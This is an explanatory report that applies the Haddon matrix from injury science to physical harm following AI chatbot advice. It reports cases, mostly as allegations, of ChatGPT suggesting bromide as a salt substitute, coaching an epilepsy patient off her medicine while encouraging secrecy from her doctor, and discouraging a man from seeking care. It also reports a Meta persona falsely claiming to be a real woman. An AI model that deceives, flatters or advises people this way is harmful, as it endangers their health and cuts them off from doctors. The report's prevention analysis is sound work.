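# Preventing injuries that follow from AI advice: the Haddon matrix applied to model, user and environment

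## Injury science and the Haddon matrix

Injury science is the branch of public health that studies how people are physically harmed and how to prevent it. It took shape in the United States between the 1940s and the 1970s, largely through work on cars and aircraft. It studies injuries much as epidemiology studies disease, by looking for causes, patterns in the population and points where someone could intervene. Its best-known tool is the Haddon matrix, named after William Haddon Jr., a physician and engineer who became the first head of the US government's highway safety agency. The matrix is a table whose rows cover the time before, during and after the damaging event, and whose columns cover the person, the object that does the damage and the surroundings. Each cell is a place to look for a preventive measure. People can now also be physically harmed by acting, or failing to act, on what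 an AI system told them (an AI-mediated injury), and the tools of injury science can help decide where to intervene to prevent this.

### From accidents to energy

According to the National Academies, people for centuries regarded injuries as either unavoidable misfortune or the result of someone's ill will. This view lasted well into the twentieth century. Armstrong (1949), in *Accident Prevention*, put accidental deaths in the United States at about 100,000 a year and observed that people had tended to accept them as more or less inevitable. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, partly blamed the word "accident", which suggests fate, chance and surprise. In their view, injuries result from specific combinations of human and environmental factors, are no more unexpected than most diseases, and are predictable enough that many can be prevented. The *British Medical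 Journal* banned the word in 2001. Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez (2014), in *Injuries are not accidents*, suggest that other journals do the same, but they don't measure what the change in vocabulary has achieved.

Hugh De Haven did much to weaken the old view. He had survived a serious crash as a pilot in the First World War and could not understand why, when other men had died in much lighter impacts. Haddon writes in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* (about 1968) that this question led to De Haven's 1942 study of workmen and others who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. Their survival showed that speed alone does not determine the outcome of an impact. The outcome also depends on how much force the body can withstand and how the impact delivers that force.

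A body that slows evenly from speed v to rest over a distance d undergoes a deceleration of v²/2d. Doubling the stopping distance, which an engineer can choose, therefore halves the deceleration. De Haven later estimated that a head hitting a surface at 50 miles an hour meets less force, if the surface gives by five or six inches, than the head of someone who slips and hits ice. John Stapp tested the limits of deceleration on himself. He went from 632 miles an hour to rest in 1.4 seconds while strapped in, an average of about twenty times gravity, and Baker and Haddon report no permanent injury.

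In 1949 John E. Gordon, an epidemiologist at Harvard, made another argument against the idea that injuries happen by chance. *From monocausality to systems thinking* (Hulme and Finch, 2015) recounts how he compared deaths from a nightclub fire with those from a typhoid outbreak among circus performers and found the same sharp early cluster in both. Injuries also varied with season, place and social class, as infections do. Gordon therefore proposed studying injuries with the three-part scheme that epidemiologists already used for infections: the host, who falls ill; the agent, which makes the host ill; and the environment in which they meet.

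Statisticians often cite horse kicks in the Prussian cavalry as a counterexample to the view that injuries are not random, because the kicks followed the Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent chance events produce. Haddon replied in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) that neither the cavalry nor the men near its horses were randomly distributed to begin with. This seems right, since chance may determine which of the men standing behind horses are kicked, but the army decides who stands there.

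Gordon's scheme had a flaw in its choice of agents. In epidemiology, an agent is something without which a particular disease cannot occur, as tuberculosis cannot occur without the tubercle bacillus. Gordon's agents of injury included a glass-panelled door and a loose board, and Haddon objected that injuries happen without either. In 1961 James J. Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell, identified what every injury does require. "Injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange," Gibson wrote, and the energy is mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical.

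Haddon reached essentially the same idea three months later without having read Gibson's paper, then extended it to agents that do harm by blocking the body's normal exchange of energy, as water does in drowning and carbon monoxide does in the blood. An agent also needs a carrier to reach the body, which Haddon called the vehicle, or the vector if it is alive. A power line is a vehicle of electricity, for example, and a poison container is a vehicle of its contents. Many preventive measures work on the vehicle because nobody can abolish mechanical energy, but a manufacturer can redesign a steering column. As late as 1980 Haddon complained that researchers still confused agent and vehicle, which was like planning malaria control without distinguishing the mosquito from the parasite.

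### What counts as an injury

Settling the agent allowed researchers to define injury exactly. *GIS and Injury Prevention and Control*, a review of mapping methods in the field, gives a standard definition in which an injury is bodily damage from acute exposure to energy, or from too little of something vital such as oxygen, when the excess or lack exceeds what the body can tolerate. The exposure may be intentional or unintentional.

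Because the definition includes lack, it covers drowning, suffocation and freezing, in which no excess energy strikes the body. Haddon called such a cause a "negative agent"; in frostbite, it is the lack of heat. SafetyLit's *The Haddon Matrix*, a short guide from a service that indexes injury research, also counts poisoning as an injury because an outside exposure interrupts the body's normal functions.

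"Acute" is the vaguer word. SafetyLit requires the exposure to last no more than a few hours, whereas Haddon required the damage to appear within 48 hours. A single brief exposure to a toxic substance whose effects appear on the third day is therefore an injury under SafetyLit's rule but not under Haddon's. Harm from taking a substance every day for a month doesn't clearly fit either rule. Haddon did not consider the line between injury and disease very important. Doctors call the result of brief exposure to a high concentration of a toxic gas an injury, and the result of long exposure to a low concentration of the same gas a disease. Haddon argued that it would be useful to call both injuries. For prevention, that broader usage seems sensible, since a slow poisoning leaves more time to intervene.

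Unintentional injuries include most crashes, falls and drownings, and intentional ones include violence and self-harm. Public health long left violence largely to the police and the courts. According to the Population Reference Bureau, US Surgeon General C. Everett Koop insisted that intentional injury should not be a matter for criminal justice alone, and by the 1990s most health scientists agreed that some of the methods used against unintentional injury would also work on violence. In 1996 the World Health Organization recommended that its member countries treat violence as a public health matter. Intent matters a great deal in deciding how to help a person, but less in protecting them from physical harm. Baker and Haddon point out that a well-designed guardrail can save lives whether the driver is drunk, inexperienced or in a suicidal crisis.

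### Building the matrix on a car crash

*Environment, roadway, and vehicle*, a chapter on traffic safety from Science Serving Society, lists factors that could each be called the cause of a single road death: the car driver's youth, the truck driver's old age, bald tyres, an unfastened belt, sparse policing, rain and the high price of sofas. The victim might have lived if any of these had been different, so singling out one as the cause is of little use. In 1972, Haddon instead sorted all such factors into a grid of three rows and three columns.

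The rows are phases of time. In the pre-event phase, factors such as drink, worn brakes and a blind junction affect whether the car crashes. The event phase lasts a fraction of a second. Who gets hurt, and how badly, depends on whether the doors hold, the steering column folds and the occupants stay inside. The post-event phase determines whether the injured live and how far they recover. Americans had badly neglected this phase. Haddon cites a survey of 133 cities and towns in which fewer than 60 per cent specified first-aid equipment for ambulances. *GIS and Injury Prevention and Control* reports that military personnel returning from conflicts overseas publicly claimed that a critically injured person had a better chance of survival in the combat zone than on an American city street.

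The columns follow Gordon's triad, except that the vehicle replaces the agent because the vehicle is the part that somebody can redesign. The host is the person at risk. In a crash, the vehicle is the car and the agent is the mechanical energy of its motion; in a poisoning, the vehicle might be a bottle. Haddon's third column, the environment, is now usually split into two. *Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response* (Salio, Pirisi and colleagues, 2022) defines the physical environment as the setting of the event and the social environment as the law and social norms that go with it. The table below gives one measure per cell, drawing on the examples in SafetyLit, *A life course approach to injury prevention*, and Baker and Haddon.

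| Phase | Host (driver or passenger) | Vehicle (the car) | Physical environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Driving sober | Regular checks of brakes and tyres | Clear sight lines at junctions | Speed limits |
| Event | Wearing a seat belt | Airbags | Roadside posts that yield when a car hits them | Enforcement of seat-belt laws |
| Post-event | First-aid skills among the occupants | Fuel tanks that resist leaks and fire | Ambulances within reach | Public money for trauma care and rehabilitation |

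The same item can appear in different cells of the matrix, as seat belts do. SafetyLit lists wearing a belt under the person during the crash, and attitudes to belts under the social environment before it. The Iowa Department of Transportation handout *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes* lists the choice of restraint under the driver before the crash. *A life course approach to injury prevention* treats the presence of a belt as a property of the car. Each placement is defensible, because a maker has to fit the belt, a person has to fasten it, and a law can influence both. The matrix is meant to make people consider every cell, so it matters little which one an item ends up in.

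Haddon also used the grid outside road safety, filling one in for an industrial machine. It lists shields over the moving parts before the event, an automatic shut-off if a worker gets caught, and an emergency release for a hand still trapped after the machine has stopped. Its bottom row is for the resulting harm to people, equipment and surroundings, with the costs of each. Later versions tend to leave this row out.

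The evidence on the matrix is mostly about its use for organising ideas. Salio and colleagues brought together ten experts to plan first-line trauma stations for war zones. The experts produced 148 items, sorted them into the grid and picked ten priorities. This helps a planning group, but the exercise did not test whether patients fared better. *Social Determinants of Health and Injury Among Children*, which applies the grid to childhood injuries, describes it as a validated model. Haddon made the more modest claim that the matrix aids judgment and teaching but contains no formula for what to do in a given case.

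### Preventing the crash and preventing the damage

Before De Haven, safety work mostly meant preventing crashes, mainly by correcting drivers. Haddon still wanted to prevent crashes, but he did not rely on that alone. The aim is to prevent death and injury, and a crash is only one step toward them, so safety work can also intervene in the step that follows.

Haddon calculated the risk of crashes over the life of a car instead of a single journey, in response to people who said crashes were too rare to design for. He found that at least one car in five would be in a crash where someone was injured by hitting the car's interior, and about one in thirty would hit a pedestrian hard enough to injure or kill. On these figures, crashes are a routine part of a car's history, and a design that assumes they won't happen leaves people unprotected.

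The second argument is probably more important for other kinds of injury. Crashes have many causes, and a measure against one leaves the rest untouched, while event-phase measures apply whatever the cause. Baker and Haddon report that between half and three-quarters of the drivers apparently responsible for the crashes that killed them had been drinking. They argue that priority should still go to whatever cuts losses most, even if it has nothing to do with the leading cause. They compare this to polio. During epidemics, parents tried to keep children away from swimming pools, which was a tiring pre-event measure. The vaccine acts later in the sequence and protects children even if they go swimming.

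Haddon quotes preliminary research by a university group on energy-absorbing steering columns, which replaced columns that pointed at the driver's chest like a spear. The group estimated that the new columns cut injuries and deaths among drivers by 70 to 80 per cent. Swedish research found that belts that hold the upper body reduced deaths by up to 80 per cent. Both early figures need some caution. The steering-column estimate came very soon after the columns went on sale, and Haddon was then in charge of the federal programme that required them.

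A protected person may also take more risks. Hulme and Finch describe this worry in sport, where headgear might fail to reduce injuries if its wearers play harder, and they cite researchers who asked for studies of the net benefit. The worry is a good reason to measure that benefit, but it applies less to protection that people barely notice. Few drivers know how their steering column folds, so few would drive faster because of it.

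### The ten countermeasures

From 1962 Haddon worked on a second tool, a list of ten general strategies for reducing damage. Haddon published its mature form in a 1970 essay, "On the Escape of Tigers", and a fuller version in the *Journal of Trauma* in 1973. By 1980 Haddon had widened the list from energy to hazards of every kind, and judged it in many respects more satisfactory than the matrix. The list focuses on what physically stands between a hazard and a body. Haddon did not sort the strategies by phase, but most fit one well enough.

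| Phase | Strategy in plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Do not create the hazard | Deciding not to make a dangerous toy |
| Before | Create less of it | Less lead in paint, lower vehicle speeds |
| Before | Stop an existing hazard from getting loose | Pasteurising milk, propping up mine roofs |
| Before | Keep people and hazard apart in time or space | Pavements, power lines out of reach |
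| During | Slow the release or change where it goes | Shut-off valves |
| During | Put a physical barrier in between | Surgeons' gloves |
| During | Change the hazard's basic qualities | Roadside poles that break away |
| During | Make the body more resistant | Immunisation, treatment for weak bones |
| After | Start countering the damage quickly | Freeing trapped miners |
| After | Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate | Physical rehabilitation |

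Some strategies belong in more than one row of the matrix. A childproof cap is a barrier, like a surgeon's glove, but it acts before any exposure. Means restriction, which makes dangerous products or places harder to reach or less dangerous, belongs in several rows.

Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, write that the list encourages planners to consider chances for prevention they might otherwise miss. Their example is the first strategy, which leads people to ask whether anyone has to make a dangerous product that is often taken for granted. They also stress that prevention is work for engineers, architects and lawmakers as well as doctors.

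A planner can often use the list without fully knowing the causes of an injury, because it covers ways of reducing damage. In Haddon's example of a fire at a chemical plant, moving the neighbours away protects them even if nobody yet knows which chemicals are burning. Neither the list nor the matrix can rank the options, so Carol Runyan later added a third dimension to the matrix, with criteria such as effectiveness, cost and freedom.

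### Active and passive protection

Haddon began using the terms "active" and "passive" protection in the early 1960s. Active protection, such as a seat belt, works only if the person acts each time, while passive protection, such as an airbag, works without the protected person doing anything. Similarly, boiling one's own drinking water is active, and a purified public supply is passive. Haddon meant the terms as two ends of a scale, with room for many measures in between, and held that public health agencies had consistently done better with measures near the passive end.

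Baker and Haddon collected evidence from American attempts to get drivers to wear seat belts. In one community with two separate television cables, viewers on one cable repeatedly saw professionally made messages about belts, but their belt use did not rise. The same campaign would have cost about seven million dollars nationwide. Buzzers and warning lights, which carmakers added to 1972 models, also had no substantial effect, because most people found a way round them. A starter lock in 1974 models worked better. It prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had gone through a sequence that included handling the belts. About half the drivers of these cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock.

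Even when a car would not start until the belt was fastened, almost half of drivers went unbelted. These early results predate belt laws, and drivers today behave differently, but the share of deaths that a measure prevents is still roughly its effectiveness multiplied by the share of people it reaches. If belts are 80 per cent effective, the upper Swedish figure, and a quarter of people wear them, they prevent at most 20 per cent of all deaths, assuming wearers crash as often as everyone else. A passive device half as effective would prevent 40 per cent if it protected everyone.

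It is hard to make a protection present for everyone. New cars are a small fraction of the cars on the road, and Baker and Haddon warned that many years would pass before most cars had starter locks or airbags. Homes are harder still because no single manufacturer controls what is in them. American home-safety programmes of the mid-century relied heavily on teaching people to be careful. Accidents not involving motor vehicles killed 61,544 people in the United States in 1941 and 59,058 in 1971. The population grew by more than half over those thirty years, so the risk per person fell, but the totals alone don't show how much of the fall was due to the teaching.

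## How a chatbot's advice ends in a bodily injury

In a car crash, energy reaches the body whatever the victim believes, but an AI-mediated injury has an extra step in which a person reads some text and decides whether to act on it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), a medical journal report, describes a poisoning that is probably the best-documented example. The report covers the chemical, the blood tests and the hospital stay in enough detail to try out the matrix, but it doesn't include the conversation that preceded the poisoning.

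### The bromide poisoning

The patient was a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He was surprised that he could find only advice about eating less sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, and he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace chloride. He then bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

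Bromide is chemically similar to chloride, but it is poisonous when it builds up in the body. The resulting condition, bromism, mainly affects the brain and skin. In the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety contained bromide, bromism may have contributed to as many as 8 per cent of psychiatric admissions. It became rare after US regulators ended the use of bromide in medicines between 1975 and 1989, so a doctor today may never have seen a case.

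The man went to an emergency department because he believed that his neighbour was poisoning him. He said at first that he took no medicines or supplements, and his physical examination was normal, but his blood tests were not. Laboratories routinely subtract chloride and bicarbonate from sodium to check whether the main charged particles in the blood balance, and the result is normally a small positive number. His was 141 − (126 + 36) = −21, which suggests that one of the measurements was wrong. The chloride reading was too high because the common test for chloride also responds to bromide, the substance that had poisoned him.

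The doctors worked this out with the help of a poison control centre, after ruling out other explanations. A dedicated test later found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre of blood, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range (0.9 to 7.3).

During his first day in hospital he grew more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. They gave him intravenous fluids, corrected his blood salts and treated the psychosis with medication. Over his three-week stay, his blood readings returned to normal and the psychosis faded. Two weeks after going home he was stable without the medication. As he recovered, he told the doctors that before he came in he had developed acne, red spots on the skin, tiredness, poor sleep, slight unsteadiness and constant thirst.

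### What nobody knows about the conversation

The doctors never saw the chat logs, so they don't know what the man asked, what ChatGPT answered, or whether he consulted it again during the three months. They infer from the dates that he used version 3.5 or 4.0. They also suspect that the text he read was about replacing chloride for another purpose, such as cleaning. If so, the statement he acted on may have been true and caused harm only because he applied it to food, in which case a developer who checked only for false statements would have missed it.

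Eichenberger and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, and got an answer that included bromide. The answer included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They presume that a medical professional would have asked. Their test makes the man's account believable, since they easily got the kind of answer he described. It doesn't establish that he received the same answer, and he may have worded his question quite differently.

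It is also hard to say what he would have done without a chatbot. By the doctors' account, he had already decided to give up chloride, and ChatGPT supplied only the substitute. People still get bromism in other ways, such as from dietary supplements and sedatives, and *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* describes a poisoning with no known source. But Eichenberger and colleagues think a medical expert would have been highly unlikely to mention sodium bromide to someone looking for a replacement for salt. That seems right, and it is the best reason to think the chatbot made a difference.

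When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case in 2025, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The company also said it was working to reduce the risks and training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

The models have changed a great deal since then. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, along with five of the health questions people most often ask AI (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, 2026). None of the four repeated the bromide error. Illingworth found the answers good but was more worried about what they left out, because a reader can't see that something is missing.

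This is encouraging, but the test is small. Nobody has the man's question, so Illingworth could only reconstruct it. Four tries are also too few to reliably detect rare failures. A chatbot that gave a dangerous answer once in a thousand times would still give four safe answers in a row 99.6 per cent of the time. And a single fresh question is an easier test than the hundredth message in a long conversation, which matters for the two lawsuits described below.

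### Where the model belongs

Putting the bromide case into the matrix requires deciding which column the model goes in. The agent is the bromide, whose chemical action did the damage. (In computing, "agent" also means a program that carries out tasks on its own, but that sense doesn't apply here.) The vehicle is the container of sodium bromide. ChatGPT carried no bromide, so it can't be the vehicle.

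In strict theory the model belongs to the social environment, because it is one more source of information. A health magazine would also go there if the man had read the same sentence in it, as would the advertisements, habits and laws that influence what people eat. Bromide affects the body in the same way wherever the idea of taking it came from.

The vehicle has its own column because somebody can redesign it, and that is a practical reason to give the chatbot one too. One company makes the chatbot, and one change reaches all its users. Unlike a magazine, which prints the same page for every reader, a chatbot answers one person and can ask what the chloride is for. If the model shared a cell with chemical sellers, relatives, hospitals and the law, a planner could easily overlook the one item that its maker can change overnight.

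So giving the model its own column, covering the AI system and the product built around it, is more useful. The user takes the host's place. The environment column covers everything else, including products on sale, health services, other people and laws.

This arrangement has drawbacks. The jar of bromide, a true vehicle that somebody could relabel or stop selling, loses its own column and becomes one item among many. The physical and social environments again share a column. The biggest drawback may be that a column headed "model" makes the model look like the same kind of cause as the chemical, although the model acts only through a person's decision. A planner who starts from this table will tend to think of the chatbot first, and so should probably fill in the environment column before the others.

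### When the event begins

The rows raise a similar problem, because the event could be the conversation, the act that followed or the exposure of the body.

The conversation is a poor choice for the event in the matrix, although it usually has a date, leaves a record and is the step the developer controls most directly. Nearly all conversations about health end with nobody hurt, and even in the bromide case the man was well when he closed the chat. If the conversation were the event, the three months in which he ate bromide would fall into the "after" row, next to his hospital treatment. The matrix would no longer separate preventing the damage from repairing it, which is its main use.

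The act would be the purchase or the first meal. The person commits himself at that point, which may matter a good deal to a court. But focusing on the act works badly when the harm comes from doing nothing, as when someone with a serious symptom stays at home.

The remaining option is to treat the exposure as the event, which is closest to Haddon's own usage. In the bromide case, the event is then the body's contact with bromide. The conversation normally comes before it, as a driver's drinking comes before a crash.

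This rule obscures how long an event can last. In a crash, only equipment that is already in place can act in time. The bromide exposure lasted three months, and the man, a relative or a doctor could have stopped it on any day. The "during" row, which in road safety consists almost entirely of engineering measures, can therefore include actions by people here. A user can also go back to a chatbot every day while the harm builds up, although the rule makes the conversation seem to end before the exposure starts.

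### The matrix filled in

Nobody seems to have published a full Haddon matrix for AI advice, so the table below is original to this report. Each cell has one possible measure, chosen to fit the bromide case.

| Phase | Model | User | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exposure | Asks what the replacement is for, and warns that bromide is poisonous to eat | Checks the idea with a doctor or pharmacist before trying it | Sellers label the chemical clearly as unfit to eat |
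| During the exposure | Links new symptoms to the earlier change of diet, and advises stopping | Notices the symptoms and stops | A relative or family doctor asks what has changed |
| After the exposure | Advises emergency care, and tells the user to mention the chemical | Tells the doctors about the chemical and shows them the chat | A poison centre and a laboratory identify the poison, and a hospital treats it |

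The case report shows a measure working from the start only in the bottom right cell, where the poison centre and the laboratory found the cause although the patient had not mentioned it. Judging by the doctors' own test of ChatGPT 3.5, the top left cell was probably empty at the time. Illingworth's answers suggest that developers have since done something to fill it. There is no evidence about the middle left cell, because nobody knows whether the man ever described his symptoms to ChatGPT.

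Measures in the user column of the matrix look weaker here than they would for a car driver. They are active protection, which means they depend on the user to act. Bromide affects the mind, so as the exposure went on the man became less able to notice what was wrong with him and act on it. By the time he sought help he suspected his neighbour. This is a reason to put more into the model and environment columns whenever the harm affects judgment.

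One case can't show whether the table is useful for other cases. In the bromide poisoning, somebody bought a product and ate it, which is the pattern the matrix handles best. Chatbot advice can also lead people to stop a treatment, put off seeing a doctor, or walk into physical danger.

### Stopping a treatment that protects

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had had epilepsy since youth. Around 2021 her medicines became less effective. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how she had near-daily seizures, took disability leave for a period, and stayed mostly at home for fear of having a seizure in public. She started using ChatGPT in 2023 and told it she saw it as a friend. By 2025 she and ChatGPT were exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week, in Chinese.

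Reporters at the *New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 of these messages. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT被指教唆癫痫患者减药致其去世，OpenAI遭起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of their article and the lawsuit, gives the order of events. In November 2025 Amazon told Wan that it was laying her off. Her job and her permission to work in the United States would both end in mid-February. Her medicine had reduced her seizures to a few a month, but she worried that it was affecting her speech, which she needed for job interviews. In January she asked ChatGPT whether she could take less of it, and the chatbot drew up a plan for stopping it entirely within weeks. She died in February 2026.

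Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT coached her to come off the medicine rapidly and completely, and encouraged her not to tell her primary care doctor (Cara, 2026, *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice*). *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026), citing the family's law firm, reports that the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, the term doctors use when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and an examination finds no other cause.

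In the bromide case, a blood test settled what harmed the man, but the conversation is missing. Wan's conversation survives at enormous length, and the two sides are likely to dispute whether stopping the medicine caused her death. Some people with epilepsy die in this way while taking their medicine as prescribed, and Wan's seizures had been hard to control for years. The parents' claim is plausible because stopping a seizure medicine quickly is dangerous, but EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) points out that no court has yet tested it.

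In the matrix, the case has no harmful product. The nearest thing to an agent is the lack of the medicine, a negative agent in Haddon's sense. The medicine had been making her body more resistant to seizures, which is one of Haddon's ten strategies, and the plan took that protection away. The exposure is best counted from when the medicine stopped protecting her, so at least part of the planned reduction falls in the "during" row. This placement is useful because somebody could still have stepped in during those weeks.

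The environment column changes most. Labels and limits on sale would not help here, since the danger lay in not taking her medicine. The entries that matter are a neurologist she trusted, a pharmacist who might notice that she no longer collected her medicine, and a way to stay in the country that didn't depend on doing well in interviews within a few weeks. Her father might also have noticed something. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes one of their regular calls, in early February, when her phone suddenly went silent.

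The case also exposes a weakness in the matrix, which treats its cells as independent, the way a seat belt still works when a guardrail is broken. If the parents are right about the secrecy, the failure in the model column also disabled part of the environment column, because a doctor can't warn against a change that the patient is hiding. Harrison Dupré reports an earlier instance from 2025, when Wan asked ChatGPT whether she could take less of another medicine than prescribed without telling her doctor. ChatGPT assured her that she could and called this a "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told the *Times* they had never heard. Anyone using the matrix for AI advice should therefore check which other protections each fault in the model might disable.

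### Delaying care

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI on 22 July 2026 over a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries usually caused by a blood clot. Quartz (2026) reports that he had consulted ChatGPT for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. According to the complaint, the chatbot told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes.

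*ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (ARY News, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the rest of the alleged sequence. ChatGPT at first advised him to consult a medical professional, but in time it stopped doing so. When he asked about a tenderness in his groin, it replied that it was probably nothing dangerous. He was in hospital the next day. His doctors said his lack of movement had probably caused the embolism. Even after the embolism, he claims, the chatbot urged him to stay at home and skip the rehabilitation programme they recommended.

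All of this is one side's account. *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers at Tech Justice Law, describes conversations that played on his faith and drew him away from family, friends and doctors. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" oversimplifies a bigger problem. The last point is fair, and the matrix already assumes it by including the user and the environment alongside the model, but it doesn't show that nothing was wrong with the model.

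If the complaint is accurate, the advice did harm in two ways. Staying still made a clot more likely, which belongs in the pre-event row. Waiting then delayed Winters's treatment once he had symptoms, by six weeks by his account, which belongs in the event row. The alleged advice against rehabilitation belongs in the post-event row. The model therefore appears in every row of the matrix, although the conversation is supposed to come before the event.

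Winters's case is unusual in that the advice may have helped to cause the illness. Usually in this pattern, a person falls ill for reasons unrelated to AI, asks a chatbot about the symptoms and gets false reassurance. The model then has no effect before the event and affects only the time until treatment, which in road safety depends on ambulances. This calls for different measures. Someone who is already ill needs to know how urgent the symptom is, and a warning about a dangerous product doesn't help with that. Winters wants a court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help, which is a measure applied to the model after the event.

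Both lawsuits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in February 2026, the day after Wan's death. In April 2025 the company had released an update that made the model overly agreeable and flattering, then reversed it. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how often current models give such advice. They are better evidence that a chatbot can gradually start telling a lonely or frightened user what they want to hear, which a single question can't reveal. In Winters's account, the chatbot at first advised seeing a doctor, but this advice disappeared over the following months.

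### A fall on the way to a meeting

Haddon worked mostly on mechanical injuries, which are harder to find among the reported cases. A Reuters investigation described the best-known case in August 2025. A 76-year-old New Jersey man, cognitively impaired since a stroke, had been exchanging romantic messages with a Meta chatbot persona. The chatbot assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying in the dark to catch a train there, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support.

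The case fits the rows of the matrix easily. The messages came before the event, the fall was the event, and the emergency care came after. The link between the messages and the fall is less clear. The chatbot wrote nothing about the ground he fell on, and he might have fallen on the way to any train. Counting any harm that follows from acting on a chatbot's words as AI-mediated would include a sprained ankle on the way to a doctor the chatbot had sensibly recommended.

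A better test is whether the advice raised the person's risk above what it would otherwise have been. The New Jersey case probably meets this test, because the invitation sent a frail and confused man out in a hurry at night to meet someone who didn't exist. The sprained ankle doesn't, because the benefit of seeing the doctor outweighed the risk of walking there. In a clearer example, a chatbot recommends a mountain path to a walker without mentioning the snow on it, and the walker slips. The advice is about the thing that causes the injury, and the developer, the walker and the people who maintain the path all have something obvious to do before the event.

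### Which of these are injuries in the strict sense

Of the four cases, only the fall clearly meets the standard definition of an injury, mainly because that definition requires acute exposure.

| Case | What harmed the body | Length of the exposure | Injury in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide | A chemical | Three months | Not by SafetyLit's limit of a few hours; unclear by Haddon's 48-hour rule |
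| Epilepsy medicine | Allegedly, the loss of a protective drug | Probably days or weeks | Doubtful; the death was from a disease |
| Embolism | A blockage in the lungs, allegedly after long rest | Weeks | No; doctors would call it a disease |
| Fall | Mechanical energy | An instant | Yes |

The epilepsy case is the hardest to classify because a seizure medicine, unlike oxygen or warmth, is vital only to someone with the disease. Extending the definition of injury to cover whatever a particular body needs would make every missed prescription that ends badly an injury, and the field would then include a large part of medicine.

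The strict definition is too narrow for deciding where to intervene. It covers the fall and an accidental overdose such as the one that killed Sam Nelson in 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* describes a lawsuit in which his parents blame ChatGPT's advice for the overdose. But the definition excludes the bromide poisoning and both cases in which a chatbot allegedly steered a sick person away from medical care. The matrix works for all of these cases because it depends on the order of the steps, not on how quickly they follow one another. Haddon was also willing to call a slow poisoning an injury.

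One drawback of the broader usage is that official injury figures mostly follow the narrower definition. A hospital would probably record Winters's embolism under diseases of the circulation, so nobody searching its injury records would find him.

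## The case for prevention in the model

Every case above involved a chatbot that one company had designed and could redesign. Researchers in the injury-control tradition would therefore examine the chatbot before the user. A safer design protects people who are tired, frightened or misinformed as well as those who check everything.

### From the driver to the car

Americans had this argument about road safety decades ago. Insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit, in the late 1950s. According to The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, the Institute helped shift the debate from avoiding crashes to surviving them, which put less of the responsibility on drivers and more on carmakers. It was calling for safer designs before the country had a federal highway safety agency. Haddon ran that agency before becoming the Institute's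 president in 1969.

The Institute crash-tests cars and publishes the results, and buyers then ask for the cars that did well. This made safety a selling point for carmakers instead of a burden, even though the Institute can't order them to do anything. The Regulatory Review argues that this saved lives that federal action alone would not have saved, but doesn't estimate how many.

Chatbot safety still places much of the burden on the user, as campaigns for careful driving once placed it on drivers. OpenAI did this when it answered questions about the bromide case partly by pointing to its terms of service. Oviedo-Trespalacios, Peden and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of using ChatGPT to obtain common safety-related information and advice*, reviewed ChatGPT 3.5's answers on nine safety topics, including phone use at the wheel, children near water and falls in old age. They found that the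 answers also emphasized individual responsibility and included incorrect or potentially harmful statements.

The argument from reach is stronger for chatbots than for cars. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an article in the journal *eClinicalMedicine*, cites OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people who use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week. Nobody knows how many of them come to harm, but at a hypothetical rate of one in 100,000, it would be about 2,300 people a week. A change to the model that halved that rate would spare about 1,150 of them without anyone having to attend a course or read a leaflet. Unlike a new car design, the change could reach every user in a day.

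Control over the design also sets chatbots apart from other sources of health advice. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, points out that misinformation is inherent in social media because anyone can post there, whereas engineers should be able to make a chatbot less harmful. On this view, someone who switches from TikTok to a chatbot for health information is probably safer.

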